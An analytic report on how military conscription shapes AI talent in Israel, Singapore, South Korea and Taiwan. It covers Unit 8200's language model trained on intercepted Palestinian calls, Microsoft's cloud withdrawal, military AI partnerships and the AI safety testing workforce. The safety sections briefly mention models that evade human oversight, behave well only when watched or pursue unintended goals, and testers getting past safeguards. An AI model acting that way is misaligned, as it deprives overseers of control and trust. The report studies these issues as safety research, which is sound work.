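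Long service takes most reservists away from current technology. In January 2026 the state announced AI courses for about 750 reservists and discharged soldiers, partly to close knowledge gaps caused by long wartime call-ups. The Israel Innovation Authority's *From the Front Lines to the Forefront of AI* (2026) puts the cost at more than 10 million shekels, or roughly 13,000 shekels a person. Participants learn to use AI at work, and some get help finding a first technology job, so the courses will do more for software companies than for AI research.

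### The language model built by Unit 8200

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel's signals-intelligence unit relied on reservists for AI expertise it lacked while building a large language model from intercepted Palestinian communications. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* describes the project, based on a joint investigation with the Hebrew website Local Call and The Guardian.

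The army had set up a team soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a public lecture that the team at first imagined replacing all intelligence officers with AI agents. The team made little progress. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it run the model on the unit's offline system. Existing models also handled only formal Arabic, but the unit wanted to analyse the dialects people speak on the telephone.

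The unit had the recordings it needed to solve the language problem. According to one source, it trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance.

The unit still needed people who knew how to build such a model, and the mass call-up provided them. Israelis who worked on language models at companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft joined as reservists. A security source said they brought knowledge that only a few companies in the world had. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees took part.

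The reservists presumably brought practical experience, such as how to clean training data or tell why a training run is failing. There is no evidence that they took their employers' code or models, which would normally belong to the companies. Google said its employees' reserve work in various countries is not connected to the company. Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.

Conscription mattered here because the state can recall a company's employees even if the company refuses to sell to the army. Without reserve duty, the unit would have had to hire such people at market salaries or persuade them to volunteer. Some may have come willingly after the attack, so it is unclear how much their service depended on legal compulsion. Serving conscripts may also have worked on the model, since they make up much of the unit, but no published account describes their role.

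The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the army has used it since. Intelligence officers were meant to ask it questions about particular people, such as whether two of them had ever met. Goshen said this would improve on searching several databases separately.

### Surveillance and civilian harm

Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was taking very personal information from people not suspected of any crime to train a tool that could later cast suspicion on them. Nadim Nashif, who directs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, called this a grave violation of human rights and part of a system for controlling Palestinians under occupation.

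Training a language model also gives an army a reason to collect and keep as many innocent conversations as it can, including recordings it once had reason to discard. One source gave the example of a caller who says he is waiting outside a school, which is worthless as intelligence but valuable as an example of everyday speech.

Another danger is that language models can produce false answers that sound convincing. Goshen acknowledged this, and Campbell warned that people who did not build a system tend to trust it more than its builders do. +972 Magazine previously reported on a different system, Lavender, which marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army bombed many of them, usually at home with their families, although it knew the program had a 10% error rate. Sources described the human check as a "rubber stamp".

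Several intelligence sources thought the number of arrests in the West Bank was a bigger problem than accuracy. The unit already used smaller models to transcribe and translate calls and to find people who expressed anger at the occupation. Sources said these tools, together with mass surveillance, had greatly increased arrests. The army can hold Palestinians without charge for renewable six-month terms, sometimes on vague suspicion, so even a model that made no mistakes could harm many people by giving the army more grounds for arrest.

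The army refused to answer specific questions because the subject is sensitive. It said only that professionals lead a rigorous process for using technological tools, to make intelligence as accurate as possible. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who now studies military affairs at Oxford, said such a model might detect threats that people would miss, but she also warned of false connections with serious consequences.

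In its reply, the army addressed errors without giving figures, but it did not address the collection of private calls or the number of arrests. The evidence that the project existed is strong, since Sayedoff and Goshen both spoke about it on the record. The claim that smaller models led to more arrests rests on anonymous sources, with no published arrest figures to support it. Nobody has shown what effect the large model had.

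### Microsoft's cloud and its withdrawal

Unit 8200 also depended on civilian computing to store its intercepted calls. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reports that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 to discuss moving vast amounts of intelligence to the company's European servers. CTech, citing The Guardian and +972 Magazine, reported that the unit eventually kept about 8,000 terabytes of calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Three sources in the unit told The Guardian that the system had helped prepare deadly airstrikes, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*.

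The Guardian published its findings on 6 August 2025, after months of protests by Microsoft employees over the company's ties to Israel. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms prohibited such use. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions concerned.

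Microsoft made this decision without looking at the recordings, because it does not open customers' files in such investigations. It relied on its own accounts, documents and messages, and Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. A cloud supplier can therefore sell storage to an army for years and know very little about what the army keeps there.

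Arab News relayed The Guardian's report of concerns that Microsoft employees in Israel had hidden details of the military work from senior managers. Microsoft has not confirmed this, but in its final account of the affair it promised clearer guidance for employees outside the United States who hold security clearances. An engineer with a clearance may have to keep secrets for the state about a project that his employer needs to examine. This conflict is likely to be more common in countries where many engineers have served in intelligence.

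The withdrawal was limited. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, some of them for military purposes. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the company still provides software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, June 2026) reported that the company would apply stricter human rights checks to its work with security bodies worldwide and give employees new ways to raise concerns.

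An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army, according to SecurityWeek. The claim is plausible because the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud, though the official had an obvious reason to make it. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the army from using its other Azure subscriptions for the same purpose.

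The decision probably had little effect on what reservists had already contributed to the language model. The unit would keep the skills that engineers had passed on to it even if Microsoft closed an account.

### Partnerships in Singapore and South Korea

Singapore and South Korea have made formal agreements to bring civilian AI into their armed forces. Singapore's Digital and Intelligence Service signed one with AI Singapore, the national AI programme (OpenGov Asia). South Korea's defence ministry has chosen companies to build a military language model (강, 2026, *242억원 '국방 특화 LLM' 사업 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소시엄 우협 선정*). It is also setting up five AI centres shared by the forces, industry and universities (양, 2026, *한남대, 268억 규모 '국방 AI 인재양성사업' 주관기관 선정*).

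| | Singapore's agreement | South Korea's language model | South Korea's five centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main civilian partners | AI Singapore | Hanwha Systems and Naver Cloud | Hannam University, research bodies and companies |
| Published budget | None | 24.2 billion won | 26.8 billion won |
| Period | Unclear | September 2026 to February 2030 | 2026 to 2030 |
| What the forces gain | Methods, courses and recruits | Models for command and control | Computing, advice and training |
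| Announced role for conscripts | Recruitment into technical service | None | None |

#### AI Singapore and the digital service

The Singaporean service wants to use large language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, in its operations. It plans to use two AI Singapore programmes, one for joint projects with industry and the other an apprenticeship for aspiring AI engineers. Its staff can take AI Singapore's courses. Some apprentices will work on defence projects and may receive job offers.

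The agreement involves conscripts as future recruits. AI Singapore tells students in its outreach programme about national service and careers in the digital service, including the work-learn scheme for digital specialists. A student who already knows some machine learning can hear about the scheme in time to apply. Conscripts who join may also benefit from the courses, although it is unclear how many take them or work with the apprentices.

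Knowledge could also return to civilian AI when digital specialists finish their four years. Under the agreement, they count as part of the national supply of AI workers, but they cannot take classified data or models with them. No published results yet show how much either side has gained.

#### A language model for South Korean commanders

The South Korean model is meant to combine text, images, video, sound, and sensor and radar readings, and to assess threats and suggest responses to commanders. In August 2026 the ministry named a group led by Hanwha Systems, a defence company, as preferred bidder. The group includes Naver's cloud business and beat one that included Samsung SDS, SK Telecom and LG's AI research institute. The work involves building the models, and collecting battlefield data from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other bodies and standardising it for training.

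The budget averages about 6.9 billion won a year. The whole 42-month project will cost slightly less than the government plans to spend in one year on bringing 20 AI researchers back from abroad. On that budget, the companies will probably adapt existing models instead of training a very large one from scratch. Most of the general knowledge would then move from civilian AI to the military, while the armed forces supply the data and practical problems.

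Secrecy has long made it difficult for the armed forces and civilian AI developers to share knowledge. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) explains that strict controls kept most defence data away from private companies. The South Korean government now plans "data safe zones" at five sites, where companies and research institutes can work with defence data inside a closed environment after officials have removed identifying details. Removing a soldier's name may be enough to make a repair log safe to share, but a radar recording can reveal where the radar stands even if it names nobody.

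The five centres will serve the Joint Chiefs, army, air force, navy and marines. Hannam University will manage them with partners including the telecoms company KT, and will install servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Researchers will get help preparing data and a shared platform to develop, train and run models. The university will also teach defence companies and military staff to use generative AI. Small companies and university groups could then work on military problems without buying their own servers, though any model trained on sensitive data may have to stay inside the centres.

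Neither the language model project nor the centres has an announced role for conscripts, but some conscripts could still take part. South Korea's AI pilot for research service reserves places for government-funded and defence-industry laboratories, so a laboratory working on military AI could employ a research conscript. Naver was not among the large companies recommended for the pilot. Ordinary conscripts might attend the centres' courses or help to prepare data, but they serve in the army for 18 months and would have little time to contribute to a 42-month project.

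## Effects on the AI safety research workforce

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and resistant to misuse, and includes testing them for dangerous behaviour. Noh's study of small companies, the Talpiot founder study and the Bank of Korea's work on emigration did not count AI safety researchers, so conscription's effect on this small field must be inferred. The main evidence is the rules on what counts as service and the staffing of the public bodies that test AI.

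### Where a conscript could do safety research

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, in November 2024. The institute belongs to ETRI, a large government-funded electronics laboratory, and candidates apply through ETRI's recruitment site, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career*. ETRI's *2022년 2차 정규직 및 실무직 공개채용* (2022) advertised up to 37 jobs, including up to four for technical research personnel, conscripts who do research as their service. That was before the institute opened, and it is unclear whether the institute itself has ever employed any such conscripts.

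The general rules seem to allow a conscript to serve at the Korea AI Safety Institute, provided he does only research. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of the risks it studies: models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get around human oversight. Testing for either would probably count as research. A conscript probably could not serve in the institute's section for policy and cooperation with foreign institutes.

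A new graduate might not be the institute's first choice. It wants people who have tested language models and tried to break their safeguards, which a machine learning student could have done for a thesis. But it also values experience with safety-critical software in fields such as nuclear power and healthcare, which few 25-year-olds have.

The doctoral track may be an easier way into safety research. A student chooses his subject with his professor, and the National Research Foundation does not consider it in its ranking. A thesis on why language models mislead their testers would therefore count as service as much as one on battery chemistry. After the doctorate, however, he has to find another designated institution for the rest of his term. If no approved employer wants a safety researcher when he is finishing his studies, he will have to spend the remaining time on other work.

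Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has had an AI Evaluation Center since 2023. Government agencies and research institutes can employ research conscripts, so a body that tests AI could in principle apply for them if the reviewers accepted testing as applied research or technical development. It is unclear whether the centre or its partners have applied. The allocation formula would keep the numbers small. An employer with six researchers could request at most three conscripts, and with a score of 66 it would get two. Men born in 2005 or later cannot do research service, so this route will close before it has supplied many people.

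Singapore's AI safety institute is at Nanyang Technological University, but conscripts cannot serve there because the country has no civilian research service. A digital specialist may evaluate AI models for the armed forces, and if he studies at Nanyang, he could join a safety project during the two years of full-time study after his contract ends. The scheme might therefore supply the institute with a graduate who already knows how to test a model, but only about six years after he enlists.

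Israeli conscripts may also do some safety work without anyone calling it that. A soldier who checks whether the army's radio-transcription system gets orders wrong is making an AI system more reliable. But the army chooses which system he checks and will seldom let him publish what he finds.

### How many people South Korea could add

South Korea's AI pilot gives government-funded and defence-industry laboratories 120 places a year from 2027 to 2029. Nobody has announced how many will go to safety research. The table assumes that 1%, 2% or 5% of places do, to show the possible scale; these are not forecasts.

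| Share of the 120 places | New safety researchers a year | In service at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 2% | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 6 | 18 |

The last column adds up three yearly intakes because each man serves for 36 months. It assumes that the laboratories fill every place, although large companies have not filled their half of the pilot.

Even these small numbers would matter to the institute. In September 2026, it had only six people testing AI models, according to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026). A seventh member of the evaluation office worked on law and standards. At 5%, the pilot would recruit as many safety researchers each year as the institute's whole technical testing team. At 1%, recruiting that many would take five years, but the pilot lasts only three.

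The figures for the team come from Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament for the Democratic Party, who obtained them from the science ministry and the institute. His office also collected figures for other countries:

| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget, billion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical | Unclear | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23 |
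| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long run | More than 80 |
| Britain | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Unclear | About 122 |

The South Korean count covers one office and the British count covers a whole institute, so the totals are not directly comparable. Still, the gap between six technical testers and more than a hundred is very large, and eighteen conscripts would narrow it only slightly even if all of them worked at the institute.

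In practice they would be spread across many laboratories, some of which build weapons. A defence laboratory could reasonably describe work on a more dependable targeting system as safety research, although it would do nothing for the public institute's ability to test civilian models. Some of the researchers would also have gone into safety without the scheme, which makes the real addition smaller:

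people added = places × share for safety × share who would otherwise have done something else

If half would have worked on safety anyway, the middle estimate falls from 2.4 people a year to 1.2.

The ordinary master's track could matter more than the pilot. Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, says the institute cannot do every safety evaluation itself and wants specialist companies to take on particular fields (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). Judging whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different knowledge from judging whether it makes teenagers dependent on it. Small specialist companies could apply for the 960 master's-track places outside the pilot. If six such companies each hired one research conscript a year, they would add as many people as the highest estimate in the table.

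### What else limits safety testing

Additional researchers would help less if they lacked models to test or computers to test them on. Kim considers access to models the institute's main unsolved problem. He wants the institute to examine systems before their release, but developers do not give it access simply on request. He hopes to obtain access through diplomacy and legislation, which research conscripts can do little to advance.

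The institute also has only five servers with the graphics processors that run large models, and it rents two of those from a private cloud company. Lee's office argues that this is too few to test the largest models properly. The shortage will probably get worse, because testers used to ask a model fixed questions and now have to watch it work through long tasks with several tools. In a hacking test, for example, a model has to find a weakness in a system, break in and reach a target, and the testers repeat the test many times.

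Salaries are a smaller obstacle. If a research conscript earns 4 million won a month, 18 of them would cost 864 million won a year, about a tenth of the institute's current budget. The government could easily pay that, but unless it also bought more computers, 24 testers would share equipment that is already inadequate for six.

South Korea still has good reason to train its own testers. Kim points out that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so South Korea cannot rely only on scores from Britain or the United States. A Korean-speaking graduate can look for failures that a larger foreign team would miss.

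Training is scarce too. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the software-testing company Think for BL, says South Korea has public programmes to train specialists in AI, chips and security, but none with a curriculum and practical exercises for people who test whether AI is trustworthy. His company sells such training, so he would benefit if the government paid for more of it. If he is right, a research place would be unusually useful, since it gives a graduate three years to learn the work on the job.

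### Military skills and AI security testing

Israel is the country where military service is most likely to have influenced AI safety, because its technical units train so many people to break into computer systems. Testing advanced models for security weaknesses uses much the same skills. The Israeli company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), founded by Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, has done this testing for leading American developers. Many Israeli security companies have ties to the military's technical units, but it is unclear whether either founder learned this kind of work in such a unit, so Irregular is weak evidence for an effect of military training.

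If Unit 81 and similar units discharge 300 people a year, and one in a hundred later takes a job testing AI models, the units would contribute three people a year to that work, slightly more than the middle estimate for South Korea's pilot. The discharge figure and the one-in-a-hundred rate are both assumptions, and the rate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

What carries over from military work is clearer:

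| Skill | Use in AI safety | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | Testing whether a model can carry out an attack, or whether users can get past its safeguards | Whether the model would do harm without anyone asking it to |
| Finding faults in software | Checking which files, accounts and tools an AI agent can reach | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Reconstructing an attack from computer records | Finding out what an agent did before an accident | How to train a model that would not have done it |
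| Handling secret material | Keeping a dangerous finding from people who would misuse it | Publishing enough for others to check the result |

The ability to reconstruct events is becoming more useful. Kim wants developers to keep records of an AI agent's instructions and actions so that investigators can tell whether the user or the system was at fault. Singapore's cyber specialists learn to investigate attacks in a similar way. A former specialist would have to learn how models make decisions, but would already know how to build a reliable account from incomplete records.

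Experience handling secrets is also useful. A tester who discovers a prompt that makes a model give instructions for a biological weapon should tell the developer and not post it online. Someone who has held a security clearance will be used to deciding who needs to know what.

But security training prepares people for a fairly narrow part of the field. A soldier who defends a network assumes an enemy outside it, while many safety researchers worry about the system itself, for example that a model may behave well only when watched or pursue a goal its makers never intended. Studying these problems takes knowledge of how models learn, experiments on their internals, and often a good deal of mathematics. A Talpiot or Alonim graduate may have the mathematics, but a recruit who went straight from school to a cyber course will probably need a degree first.

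Other questions need no military skills. Engineers from a signals-intelligence unit have no obvious expertise in teenagers' use of chatbots, or in which decisions an AI agent should leave to people. Kim thinks a person should approve an action in advance if it is hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money. Deciding which actions need approval depends partly on psychology and law. A country that relied on former cyber soldiers for its safety workforce would therefore be short of people who can judge how a model should behave, even with plenty who know how to break one.

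### Paying for work that markets neglect

The best argument for using research service to support safety is economic. Companies have good reason to test for faults that would drive away their own customers, and Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging service, took part in an evaluation with the institute before deploying AI. But companies earn nothing from protecting people who don't use their products, so they will tend to spend too little on it. Kim warns that once AI systems act for their users, people who have never used AI can be harmed by tasks that others give to it.

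Public money does not currently make up for this. The science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, 224 times its planned spending on safety and trustworthiness, which is less than 30 billion won, according to 박 (2026) in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

The government could shift the balance a little by reserving ten doctoral research places a year for safety and checking what each applicant has studied, as it already does for semiconductors. This would leave the armed forces with only 15 fewer soldiers at any one time, and employers would pay the researchers' salaries. Without the check on applicants, laboratories could relabel ordinary product testing as safety work to win a place.

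Such a reserve could also influence careers. A graduate who wants to work on safety may now take a job building products because the approved posts are there. If he could serve at a safety laboratory, he would finish with three years of experience in the field. He might then leave immediately, as many research conscripts at small companies do. His departure would hurt a six-person team, but not necessarily the field if he went on to a company that tests AI.

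### State priorities and secrecy

The same scheme can also draw people away from AI safety research. 윤 reports that the government readmitted large companies to the scheme to keep AI talent in the country and help the industry find staff. None of the conditions for those companies concerns safety, and none of the nine laboratories that the science ministry recommended is obviously a safety laboratory. A graduate who cares about AI safety but wants to avoid serving in the army may well accept a place in a laboratory that works on refrigerators.

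The budget gives some idea of how the state would allocate the 120 places if it followed its current priorities. If safety received the same share of places as it does of money, it would get 120 ÷ 225, or about one place every two years. That is less than half the lowest estimate in the table. Research service could fund neglected work, as its supporters say, but the government would have to deliberately favour safety, and it has not announced a decision to do so.

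The other objection is secrecy, because safety findings are most useful when other developers can read them and fix the same fault in their own systems. In July 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the government publishes results of this kind. A conscript in a defence laboratory might run an equally good test but be unable to tell anyone outside the laboratory. Companies can also withhold embarrassing results, and have commercial reasons to. A conscript who spends three years on unpublished work may later struggle to get an academic post, which would discourage him from staying in the field.

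Some secrecy is justified, since a full description of a successful attack also helps attackers. The usual compromise in computer security is to tell the developer first and publish once the flaw is fixed. That could work for many AI flaws, but the laboratory must agree to publish, and a conscript has little power to insist.

### Disagreeing with an employer who controls your service

A safety researcher's job is to find problems that their employer may not want to hear about. A research conscript in South Korea who insists on delaying a product risks being sent to the army as well as losing his job, which is the only risk an ordinary employee would face.

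Objecting is riskiest at the start, because a man dismissed after six months still owes 15 months as a soldier. If a newcomer thinks there is a one in ten chance that an objection will get him dismissed, raising it adds an expected month and a half in the army. He would often keep quiet rather than take that chance over a problem that somebody else might report, even though a newcomer may notice faults that his colleagues have got used to.

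The doctoral track's rules on changing jobs only partly help a researcher who wants to leave his employer. Very few approved employers are likely to specialise in AI safety, so if he leaves one after a quarrel, the next suitable job may be at a competitor, and the agency can block such a move.

A researcher's right to challenge a dismissal should deter openly retaliatory firing, but it does not protect him from quieter retaliation, such as being moved to dull work or having his name left off a paper.

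The agency's complaints system is meant for reporting employers who give conscripts the wrong work, and it does not accept anonymous reports. 楊博文 notes that such misuse can lead to penalties and the cancellation of a researcher's place, so a conscript who complains may reasonably fear losing his own place. An unsafe AI model is not a breach of the military service rules, so the agency would have no obvious reason to act on a report about one.

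South Korea's general whistleblower law, the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act, is more promising. It forbids employers to punish people who report breaches of certain laws to the authorities, and lets those people report through a lawyer without revealing their names. But much of what worries safety researchers is legal and so not covered, such as releasing a model after a week of testing when it needed two months. It is also unclear how far the act protects a conscript's research place in addition to his job.

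Taiwan's research conscripts face a similar difficulty, because a man who reports a serious breach by his company may lose his own research post.

The danger of conscripts withholding criticism is smaller at a public testing body, because its staff mostly examine other organisations' products. A conscript at South Korea's institute could criticise Kakao's model without depending on Kakao for his discharge. He would be less comfortable evaluating models from the government's programme to build South Korean AI, because the state would be paying for the model, employing him and deciding whether he had completed his service.

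Lee Jeong-heon wants parliament to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over hiring. That would make it easier to publish awkward results, but it might also have an unintended effect on conscripts. If the institute can employ them now, it is presumably because ETRI is a designated institution, so after separating from ETRI it might need its own designation before it could employ them.

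Even if the institute were independent, it could not stop a release, because it only supplies evidence and the company and the government decide what to do with it. A conscript's warning would have to persuade people who may want the product on sale, so it is more important that he can give it safely. The Military Manpower Administration could let any researcher who reports a safety problem in good faith move to another designated institution, including a rival, without lengthening his service. With perhaps a few dozen people in such jobs, the rule would have almost no effect on the armed forces.
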